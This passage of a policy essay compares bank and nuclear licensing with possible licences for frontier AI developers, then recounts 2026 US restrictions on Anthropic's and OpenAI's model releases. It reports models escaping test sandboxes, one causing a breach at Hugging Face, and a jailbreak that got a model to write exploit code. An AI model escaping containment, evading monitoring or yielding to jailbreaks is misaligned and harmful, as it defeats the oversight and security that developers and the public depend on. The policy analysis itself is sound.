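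| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017, and soon began work on a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on the bank's interest-rate models |
| December 2022 | Warned colleagues in a memo that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
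| February 2023 | Named the bank to the Federal Reserve Board as an example of significant risk |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting the memorandum when the bank failed |

The collapse came sixteen months after the six liquidity findings. Supervisors spent more than seven of those months on a memorandum that they never delivered and that would have been only an informal step.

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The oldest on the Federal Reserve's list dates from June 2019. Thirteen concern information technology, data or cybersecurity, six concern liquidity, and one concerns interest rates. Even the liquidity findings cover matters such as the design of stress tests and the plan for raising emergency funds. A bank could have satisfied many of them by producing better documents while keeping the same bonds and nervous depositors. From July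 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, and its managers responded in part by adopting less conservative assumptions. According to the review, those failures broke a regulation and should have led to an urgent finding, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as operational.

Explaining the delay, staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. The supervisors considered lowering the bank's governance rating in late 2021 but held back, partly because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. San Francisco's supervisors formally had the power to change ratings, but in practice they sought agreement from the Federal Reserve Board's staff in Washington. The memorandum had to pass through San Francisco, two groups of Board staff and the California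 regulator.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were also thinly staffed while the bank was growing fastest. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. About eight people supervised the bank until it passed $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve then approved a team of 20, of whom 15 were in place by the end of 2022. Even so, the Board's staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, likewise found that supervision had not evolved with the bank's risks.

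Officials still disagree about how far to blame the rules for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The 2023 review argued that looser requirements, adopted after a 2018 law, had weakened supervision. Under the old rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and its reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower. A new independent assessment commissioned by Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman rejects the idea that the rule changes stopped supervisors from acting. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* reports the assessment's preliminary finding that the main causes were unclear authority and poor accountability. It also reports Bowman's statement that none of the 54 supervisory findings issued since 2019 required the bank to address its core financial risks. As Campbell (2026)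 points out in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, the assessment re-examines three earlier government reviews, so most of its evidence is not new.

The two accounts are more compatible than their sponsors suggest. Supervisors had enough power to act under the looser rules, but the stricter ones would have turned a matter of judgement into a clear breach, which is easier to act on. Bowman has since begun reorganising bank supervision into five regions and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. If the 2023 review is right, raising that threshold carries a risk, because an earlier increase delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

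The nuclear hold point is the most useful comparison for AI. At a hold point, the licensee has to stop until it persuades the regulator to sign off, and every week of delay costs it money. The bank kept operating while the Federal Reserve's staff gathered evidence and sought agreement, so delay cost it nothing until the day it failed. A regulator with a hold point can keep work stopped by declining to sign, while supervisors who can only issue findings have to be willing to escalate.

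Banking law contains some automatic steps. American regulators must impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital ratio falls through set levels. Silicon Valley Bank's ratio never fell to those levels, because the rules let the bank leave out the unrealised losses on its bonds when calculating its capital.

### Changing products and bad projects

Licensing the firm makes most sense when its products change faster than anyone can review them. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast drugs with financial services. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker will rarely do anything that makes it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think frontier AI is more like banking. A model that passed every test may be dangerous months later because its developer has connected it to new tools or somebody has found a way around its safeguards. Two models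 that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, if one is a capable agent and the other can provide information about making biological weapons. Supervisors who follow the whole company have at least some chance of noticing this danger, which a regulator that judges each model separately could miss.

The objection is that a good organisation can still run a bad project. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, which had emerged from the financial crisis with a strong reputation for managing risk, lost about $6 billion on one portfolio of credit derivatives run from London. No general assessment of the bank's management would have identified that portfolio. The bank survived because it had enough capital to absorb the loss.

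AI developers have no equivalent cushion. Marlow could hold billions of dollars in reserve to compensate victims, but the money would not recover stolen weights or stop an attack already under way. Bank regulators can accept individual failures because they assume that the firm can survive them and the public will not suffer much. An entity licence based on the same assumption is therefore riskier in AI than in banking. This is a reason to add hold points before the few steps that Marlow could not reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

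Regulators may also misjudge an organisation, as the case of Silicon Valley Bank suggests. Supervisors rated its managers satisfactory for five years. In 2022 one of its directors told them that controls always lag growth, and a frontier AI developer may well grow faster than the bank did.

### Conditions for an AI developer

Suppose a legislature made Marlow apply for an entity licence modelled on these two regimes. Some of its conditions could go into force now.

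Model security is probably the easiest to regulate. The licence could require Marlow to list every person and program able to copy a model's weights, log each use of that access, and keep the weights on approved machines. Inspectors could check the list against the real system and hire specialists to attempt a theft. The regulator would also have to specify which kinds of attacker Marlow must be able to resist, because defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Nuclear licensees already need an approved security plan for each site and must update it when the risks change. Marlow could work under a similar plan.

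A regulator could easily require Marlow to report incidents, but it would need to define "incident" carefully. Marlow would have to report if anyone copied weights without permission, if a model reached a network outside its test environment, or if a model disabled the software monitoring it. The licence could require a first report within 24 hours and allow longer for an explanation. It should also cover near misses, since a lucky company could otherwise go years without reporting anything. Inspectors would still need to search the logs themselves, because Marlow cannot report an event that its monitoring missed.

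The condition on stopping a run would have to require Marlow to name people, on duty at all times, who could halt any training run without asking the chief executive, and to test the mechanism regularly. It would also have to give the regulator the power to order a halt, as condition 31 does for ONR. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 suggests that halting a run is practical. In one respect, stopping a run is easier than shutting down a reactor, which needs cooling for a long time afterwards. Marlow could save its progress and resume later, provided it kept the saved model secure.

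It is harder to say when the duty officer must use that power. Engineers set a reactor's operating limits using their understanding of how the fuel and coolant behave. Marlow could set a few comparable limits, such as an unauthorised network connection or a score above an agreed level on a test of hacking ability, but no measurement shows whether a model is dangerous in general. For the same reason, nobody can yet write an AI version of the capital ratio. Regulators could demand a safety case from Marlow, which would probably expose weak reasoning, but they would have no settled standard for judging whether its argument was good enough.

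A regulator could already set conditions on people and staffing, though they would be imprecise. The licence could make one named executive responsible for security and another for safety testing, and both could face a fitness test. Because the regulator does not know how many safety researchers a frontier developer needs, it could copy the nuclear practice of having the company set out its own staffing needs and assess any reorganisation against them, so that Marlow could not quietly disband a team. Marlow would also need enough in-house expertise to judge the work of outside testers. Aviation regulators, who let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft, also depend on such expertise.

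Condition 22 of the nuclear licence, which covers modifications to existing plant, could be the model for a rule on updates. Marlow would sort its updates by the harm they could do if it had misjudged them. It would deal with those that could do little harm itself and send the rest to an internal safety committee and the regulator. Its four small corrections would go through quickly. The powerful fifth update should go to the regulator, but would do so only if Marlow's staff recognised its importance beforehand or tested for it before anyone used the new version.

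The failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests one more condition: a deadline for fixing each serious problem the regulator finds. If Marlow missed a deadline, it could not start another run above a stated size until the regulator had confirmed the fix. Marlow could ask for an extension, but its chips would sit idle while it made its case.

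## What counts as one run, one model or one developer

A regulator that forbids Marlow to start another run above a stated size needs a way to tell a new run from the continuation of an old one. Project approval for one run does not extend to the next, so the law has to define where a run ends and when a changed model becomes a new one. Licensing an entity requires the law to define where the company ends, because a sister company or a contractor may do the dangerous part of the work. The boundaries of a licensed site are clearer, although a developer can spread one run across several data centres.

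### Where a run begins and ends

Regulators usually measure a run by its arithmetic operations. For one common kind of language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that make up the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^26 operations, the size of Marlow's run. The European Commission tolerates an error of 30% of the reported estimate, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^25 operations for a run that used slightly more than 10^26.

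Deciding which operations to count is harder. Long runs often fail partway, and engineers then go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and continue from there. Suppose a run of 9 × 10^25 operations loses 2 × 10^25 to a fault and repeats them. The chips have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but only 9 × 10^25 of them shaped the finished model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting all the computing a developer uses, including abandoned branches, because narrower rules make it easier to understate the total. It reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would leave abandoned branches out. The European Commission counts computing that contributes to a model's abilities, which seems to exclude the lost stretch. This run would therefore cross a threshold of 10^26 only if all its operations were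 counted.

Project approval also raises the question of whether a restarted run is still the one the regulator approved. It presumably is if the engineers resume with the same data and settings, but this is much less clear if they change the data before resuming or train two different versions from the same checkpoint.

The European Commission also counts the computing used to produce synthetic data, meaning training material generated by another model, even if the developer throws the material away. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. But none of this computing counts if the data is publicly accessible, since nobody could reliably tell the data from other public data. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free public resources, except for those that the same developer released shortly before, perhaps within six months.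 Without that exception, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then leave the computing used to train it out of the total.

Reinforcement learning makes the length of a run almost arbitrary. A developer can stop, test the model, adjust the rewards and start again the next day. It could describe a month of this as one run or thirty. The compute involved is no longer trivial. Pre-training once took roughly 99% of a model's training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that post-training already took 10% to 20%.

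The largest disagreement is over distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Suppose Marlow distils its model into a small one using 2 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission does not count the training of the larger "parent" model, so the total is 2 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues would count it, for a total of 3.2 × 10^26, sixteen times as much. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of the more powerful model from which DeepSeek had distilled some of V3's abilities.

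A model that learned continuously from its customers would have a training run with no end. If the law counted all the computing used to serve customers, any popular model would eventually cross the threshold, even if it had learned little. But if the law counted none of it, the model could change a great deal without a new permit.

Developers can also make AI more capable without training anything, by giving a model more time to reason, connecting it to tools, or setting hundreds of small models to work on parts of one task. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that extra reasoning at the time of use threatens rules based on the scale of pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a team of small models is safer than one large model just because each small model took less computing to train. They also raise the case of a model above the training threshold that discovers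 a more efficient design for its successors, which might then fall below the threshold.

### When a changed model becomes a new one

The European Commission concedes that techniques such as distillation and merging make models hard to separate, so it defines a model broadly. Under this definition, a model begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the same developer later does to it, before or after release.

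This works reasonably well for the EU's rules, which require developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. It would work badly for permits, because if the regulator approved Marlow's pre-training run and then treated every later version as the same model, the powerful reinforcement learning update would need no further approval.

The boundary is different when another company changes the model. That company normally becomes responsible for a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed what a model could do with far less compute. The European Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold and describes the rule as mainly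 forward-looking.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for looking at the firm

These problems are part of why Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a firm-based trigger. Their main example of a model-based trigger is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of "covered models" to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

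*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) describes how the bill's definition of a covered model changed before the veto. In May 2024 the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The performance test would have caught capable models that developers had learned to train with fewer operations. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped this test and added a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would be covered separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

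Because a run had to meet both thresholds, the final version would have covered fewer models of a given size as computing became cheaper. Casper and colleagues instead recommend separate thresholds for money and computing, either of which would be enough, because a developer can otherwise substitute one for the other. Human-written data is expensive but requires no computing, while machine-written data is cheap but requires a lot of it.

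Ball and Ramakrishnan build their argument from five premises:

1. **Training compute is an increasingly poor guide to danger.** No research shows that catastrophic risk begins at 10^26 operations. Supporters of SB 1047 treated the figure as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. But around the time of the veto OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, and observers disagree about o1.
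2. **Compute is hard to define.** Questions about restarts or synthetic data have several reasonable answers. Different states could choose different ones, and developers have an incentive to prefer whichever keeps a model below the threshold.
3. **No other property of a model works better yet.** A law could refer directly to dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive, but researchers disagree about how to measure them. If a bad test result brought a developer under the law, the developer would also have a reason not to run the test.
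4. **Some dangers come from the company as a whole.** A stolen algorithm is one example.
5. **Companies are easier to follow than models.** Five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and legislators without technical training can track their spending more easily than their training methods.

The o1-mini example makes the evidence for the first premise look stronger than it is. Their estimate of the model's size comes from a parameter count in research by Microsoft, and they say it could be mistaken. Better accounting could also close some of the gap. If developers had to add the teacher model's training compute to a distilled model's total, as Casper and colleagues propose, many small but capable models would count as large. This change would not account for reasoning time, which no training threshold measures. The third premise is probably the strongest, because developers' own tests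 are still the main source of knowledge about their models, and a law should not discourage that testing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mainly about the trigger, so a legislature could accept all five premises and still require approval for each new model. It would then have to define "new model". For disclosure rules, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a way to avoid that definition. Developers would report new dangerous abilities at regular intervals, and would report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability, whether they called it a new model, an update or something else. The company would still have to judge in advance whether the gain will be large.

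### Small firms, new firms and joint projects

In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, a response to a draft report on Californian AI policy, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) by contrast prefer compute thresholds, combined with other tests, to thresholds based on the developer. They argue that training compute is clear, measurable, difficult to manipulate and still strongly correlated with ability. They also expect every threshold to become obsolete without updates.

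A spending test would also need updating. If a company's AI spending doubles every year, a company that spends $130 million today will pass $1 billion in three years, perhaps without ever approaching the frontier. Meanwhile, cheaper training lets companies build dangerous models for less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that a spending test would need changing much less often than a compute threshold.

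The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, favours a definition that changes as the technology advances, and cites the EU's legal test of whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. A relative test would need less updating, but a developer might not know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend partly on what rivals released in the meantime.

A small firm could be the bigger problem, because it could distil a leading model, or fine-tune one whose weights are public, for far less than $1 billion. The $6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 understates the cost of building a model from scratch, but a firm that starts from someone else's model avoids most of that cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for the remaining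 risks. They would still want special rules for the largest developers, whose models would present dangers first.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test counts planned as well as actual spending, so it would cover a well-funded start-up before it had spent the money, but not one that planned to spend $900 million.

Joint projects can make it unclear which company counts as the developer, even when nobody is trying to avoid the law. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* points out that several parties increasingly train a model in stages, so none of them bears the full cost. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and has an interest in high thresholds, but the observation is sound. One company might pre-train a model, another supply the reinforcement learning tasks, and a third sell the result.

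Casper and colleagues would treat legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer. That would cover a joint venture, but not a company that downloads a stranger's model and continues training it. The European Commission instead holds whoever puts the model on the market responsible. If Marlow hires a contractor to develop a model and sells it under its own name, Marlow is responsible. For a consortium, the coordinator is usually responsible. These rules let the authorities hold somebody to account after a sale, but they are less useful for protecting a model during training, when the weights may be on the contractor's machines. An entity licence would have to require Marlow to control its contractors' security, or require the contractors to hold licences as well.

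### One model family under three definitions

Suppose Marlow needs a permit for each new model. The law could define "new" in three ways. The first uses SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a new model and 3 × 10^25 for a fine-tuned version, without its cost conditions. The second follows the European Commission's approach and treats everything Marlow makes from one large run as the same model. The third requires a permit whenever tests find a dangerous ability that the regulator has not already approved. Neither SB 1047 nor the EU guidelines set up a permit system, so the table uses only their boundaries between models.

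| Event | Operations | New permit by operation count? | New permit by descent? | New permit by ability? |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Marlow pre-trains the large model | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Once tests find a dangerous ability |
| The run fails and resumes from a checkpoint | 3 × 10^25 repeated | No | No | No |
| Marlow makes four small corrections | 10^23 each | No | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning makes the model far better at finding software flaws | 4 × 10^25 | Yes, if this counts as fine-tuning | No | Yes |
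| Marlow distils a small model with the same skills | 2 × 10^25 | No, unless the teacher's training counts | Unclear | No |
| Marlow links 200 copies of the small model to outside tools | None | No | No | Yes, if the team can do something new and dangerous |
| The large model keeps learning from customers | 10^24 a week | In week 30, if the weeks add up | No | Whenever tests find a new danger |
| Another company fine-tunes the large model on virus research | 10^25 | No | Depends on what Marlow discloses | Yes, if the model gains a dangerous ability |

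If the law counts models by descent, Marlow certainly needs only one permit, and its most dangerous update does not require another. Counting operations covers that update only if the law treats reinforcement learning as fine-tuning. The ability test catches most of the dangerous events, but only after the ability exists. It also misses the distilled model, which has no new skills but is cheaper to run in large numbers and quicker to copy.

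Under the descent rule, whether the virus research needs a permit depends, oddly, on what the other company knows about Marlow's original run. If the company knows or can estimate the run's total, the threshold is a third of it, or 10^26 operations. The company used 10^25, so it needs no permit. If it can't estimate the total, the European Commission's fallback is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the same work needs a permit. Marlow could therefore change whether its customers need permits by publishing or withholding the total.

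Under an entity licence, Marlow could do everything in the first seven rows without a new permit. If the company in the last row spends less than $1 billion a year, it would not need a licence.

A legislature can draw different boundaries for different duties. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that closely related models could share their paperwork, while rules against particular dangers extend to derivatives and distilled models. Marlow could then file one set of documents for the whole family, but would have to protect the small model's weights as carefully as the large one's.

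### When permission must come

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that a check before release can come too late. In July OpenAI reported that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day earlier OpenAI had described a separate incident, in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The sandbox was a test environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems.

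OpenAI improved its test security after the Hugging Face attack, but in September its agents escaped again and the company paused training for a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). These incidents all come from one company that disclosed them, so they are weak evidence of how often models escape across the industry. Still, a law that required approval only before release would not have applied to a model in testing, however much it damaged other people's systems.

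A permit before training would come early enough, but the reviewer would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. Developers can estimate a run's operations before it begins, and EU rules require them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Research on scaling has also found that general performance improves fairly predictably with more computing and data, but particular abilities are harder to foresee. Bullock and colleagues write that developers cannot readily predict everything a frontier model will be able to do, and may not know even after they have built it.

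OpenAI's Astra model is a recent example. The company first judged that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework, at which a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran more tests, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the model met the threshold. A regulator could have acted on the early warning, but a reviewer working from a training plan could hardly have settled the question when the developer itself needed further testing to be sure.

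The reviewer can ask different questions at different times. Before the run, Marlow could show the reviewer how it will contain the model, protect the weights and halt the training. Marlow doesn't need an exact forecast of the model's abilities to do this, but the sandbox has to be strong enough for the most capable model the run might plausibly produce. This check can still miss weaknesses. OpenAI's test security failed again just after its engineers had strengthened it, and an outside inspector might well have approved it too.

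Reviewers cannot assess what a model can do until there is something to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that abilities are hardest to establish during training and may not be settled until it ends. A hold point partway through training would therefore give the reviewer incomplete evidence, but more than a protocol could. OpenAI treats full safety cases for training as an aspiration, because unexpected complexity at each new level of ability makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power.

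Marlow's hold points could depend on its running total of operations. Marlow might test the model and wait for consent after pre-training, and again after every 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The update that made the model much better at finding software flaws would then involve four stops, whether Marlow called it a new run, a new model or an update. The linked copies of the small model would involve no stops, because Marlow did no training to create them. To cover those copies, the regulator would need a separate hold point before Marlow gave any model new tools or access to an outside network.

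## How the United States controlled individual model releases in 2026

No federal law requires an American developer to get permission before releasing a model, but in June 2026 the government restricted two companies' releases. It used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers instead of the public. Officials judged each model separately and published no standard for doing so, so the episode was an unplanned trial of project approval, applied at release.

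The events began in April, when Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted it to selected organisations. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in March, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. That label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the two sides were soon in court.

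### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Much of the order concerns defending computer systems against attack. Section 3, on new models, gave agencies 60 days to create a set of tests and a framework for developers.

The tests are classified and measure how good a model is at hacking. Agencies also had to choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Because the threshold is based on ability, nobody has to count training operations or audit a company's spending. But a developer that can't see the tests can't tell whether its model qualifies, and has to ask.

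The framework is voluntary and gives developers three options. They can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The access period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Section 3 gives officials no power to refuse a release if the tests go badly, so on paper the framework is a form of notification.

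Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This stops agencies from finding a licensing power in section 3, but doesn't affect any power that Congress has given them elsewhere, which section 5 expressly preserves. The disclaimer is therefore narrower than the description a White House official later gave reporters, which was that the order bars such requirements. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that felt coerced could not use the disclaimer as grounds to sue.

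The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money, and that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers.

The order gave the leading roles to the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* contrasts this with giving a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that already tested models under agreements with developers. But within weeks, CAISI was doing much of the visible testing.

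### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. A weaker model then handles the blocked requests.

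At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The Atlantic Council cites reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that developers' automated work stopped mid-task and that companies switched to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models.

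The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong.

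No single official had the final say. On 26 June Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. A day later Axios reported that other agencies thought it was safe to release Fable 5 again, but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ending the controls recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks in its models, coordinate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The letter also said Mythos 5 would remain confined to approved American organisations. Anthropic separately promised government testers early access, staff to work with them and a large amount of computing power. These are standing conditions on a company, like those an entity licence would contain, but they came from a private negotiation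 over one model and bound only Anthropic.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

The government intervened in OpenAI's release while Anthropic's case was still unresolved. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

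The limited preview started on 26 June. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The law firm Steptoe notes in *The Weekly Inference* that the list of roughly 20 organisations was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI describes the arrangement as a short-term step that should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

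CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said the talks led to many changes. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

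The White House disputed that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's announcement a week earlier, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen Commerce remove a competitor's product from the market in one evening, so its consent is weak evidence that the system was voluntary.

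### The framework and the later releases

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed this on 3 August and announced a meeting with industry for the next day, but gave no details of the framework's contents. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it.

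By September, a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and open-source developers had largely missed the preview. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

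The table gives the known timing of each review.

| Model | Known government action | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export controls three days after release | 19 days without public access |
| Mythos 5 | The same controls | 14 days before some American organisations regained access |
| GPT-5.6 | About a month of previews, then a request for a limited launch | 13 days between limited and public release |
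| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | OpenAI delayed it to add its own tests |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Unclear | Unclear |

The later models also came out in stages. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September and reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic likewise offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, which apply through its own verification programmes, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying customers access within days.

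OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra covers the company's tests and monitoring at length but mentions no government review. A review under the framework could still have happened without any public record, because the executive order allows for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms.

The contrast between OpenAI's two models is still odd. The government vetted GPT-5.6's first customers one by one, even though OpenAI judged that the model fell short of the Critical level of hacking ability. Astra reached that level, but OpenAI announced a staged release without mentioning any such vetting. Officials may have had more confidence in Astra's safeguards, or they may have finished their work before the announcement. Published criteria would at least have let outsiders check whether the government had treated the two models consistently.

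### The security case

The administration had good reason to worry about the underlying model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept that skill from the public. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If a serious jailbreak had spread, attackers could have used it within hours, long before Congress could pass a law. A limited release gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses first.

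David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, has given the fullest public defence of the June order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

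Anthropic's tests weaken this case considerably, because removing Fable 5 protects nobody from the exploit if a small, cheap model can write it too. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government could still reply that one successful jailbreak suggested worse ones existed. That would have been a reason for a few days of intensive testing, but it is much less clear that it justified a ban on all foreign access, and the government never published the evidence that might settle the question.

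### Approval without rules

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and co-wrote the case for regulating developers instead of models, could not tell whether the June order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Steptoe quotes Ball calling it "simply cartoonish". OpenAI's treatment two weeks later made the first explanation less likely, since the government was now restricting a company it was on better terms with. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from it that officials had not singled Anthropic out. But the government treated OpenAI more gently, with a request and a month of discussion, whereas Anthropic got an order on a Friday evening. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also celebrated that order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

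Adam Conner makes the broadest criticism in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the June order turned a voluntary programme into licensing because every developer now knows what may happen if it says no. He also argues that secret approval invites favouritism. Officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay one company's release while approving a competitor's because the president's family had invested in it. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but people outside the process would be unlikely to find out if it had.

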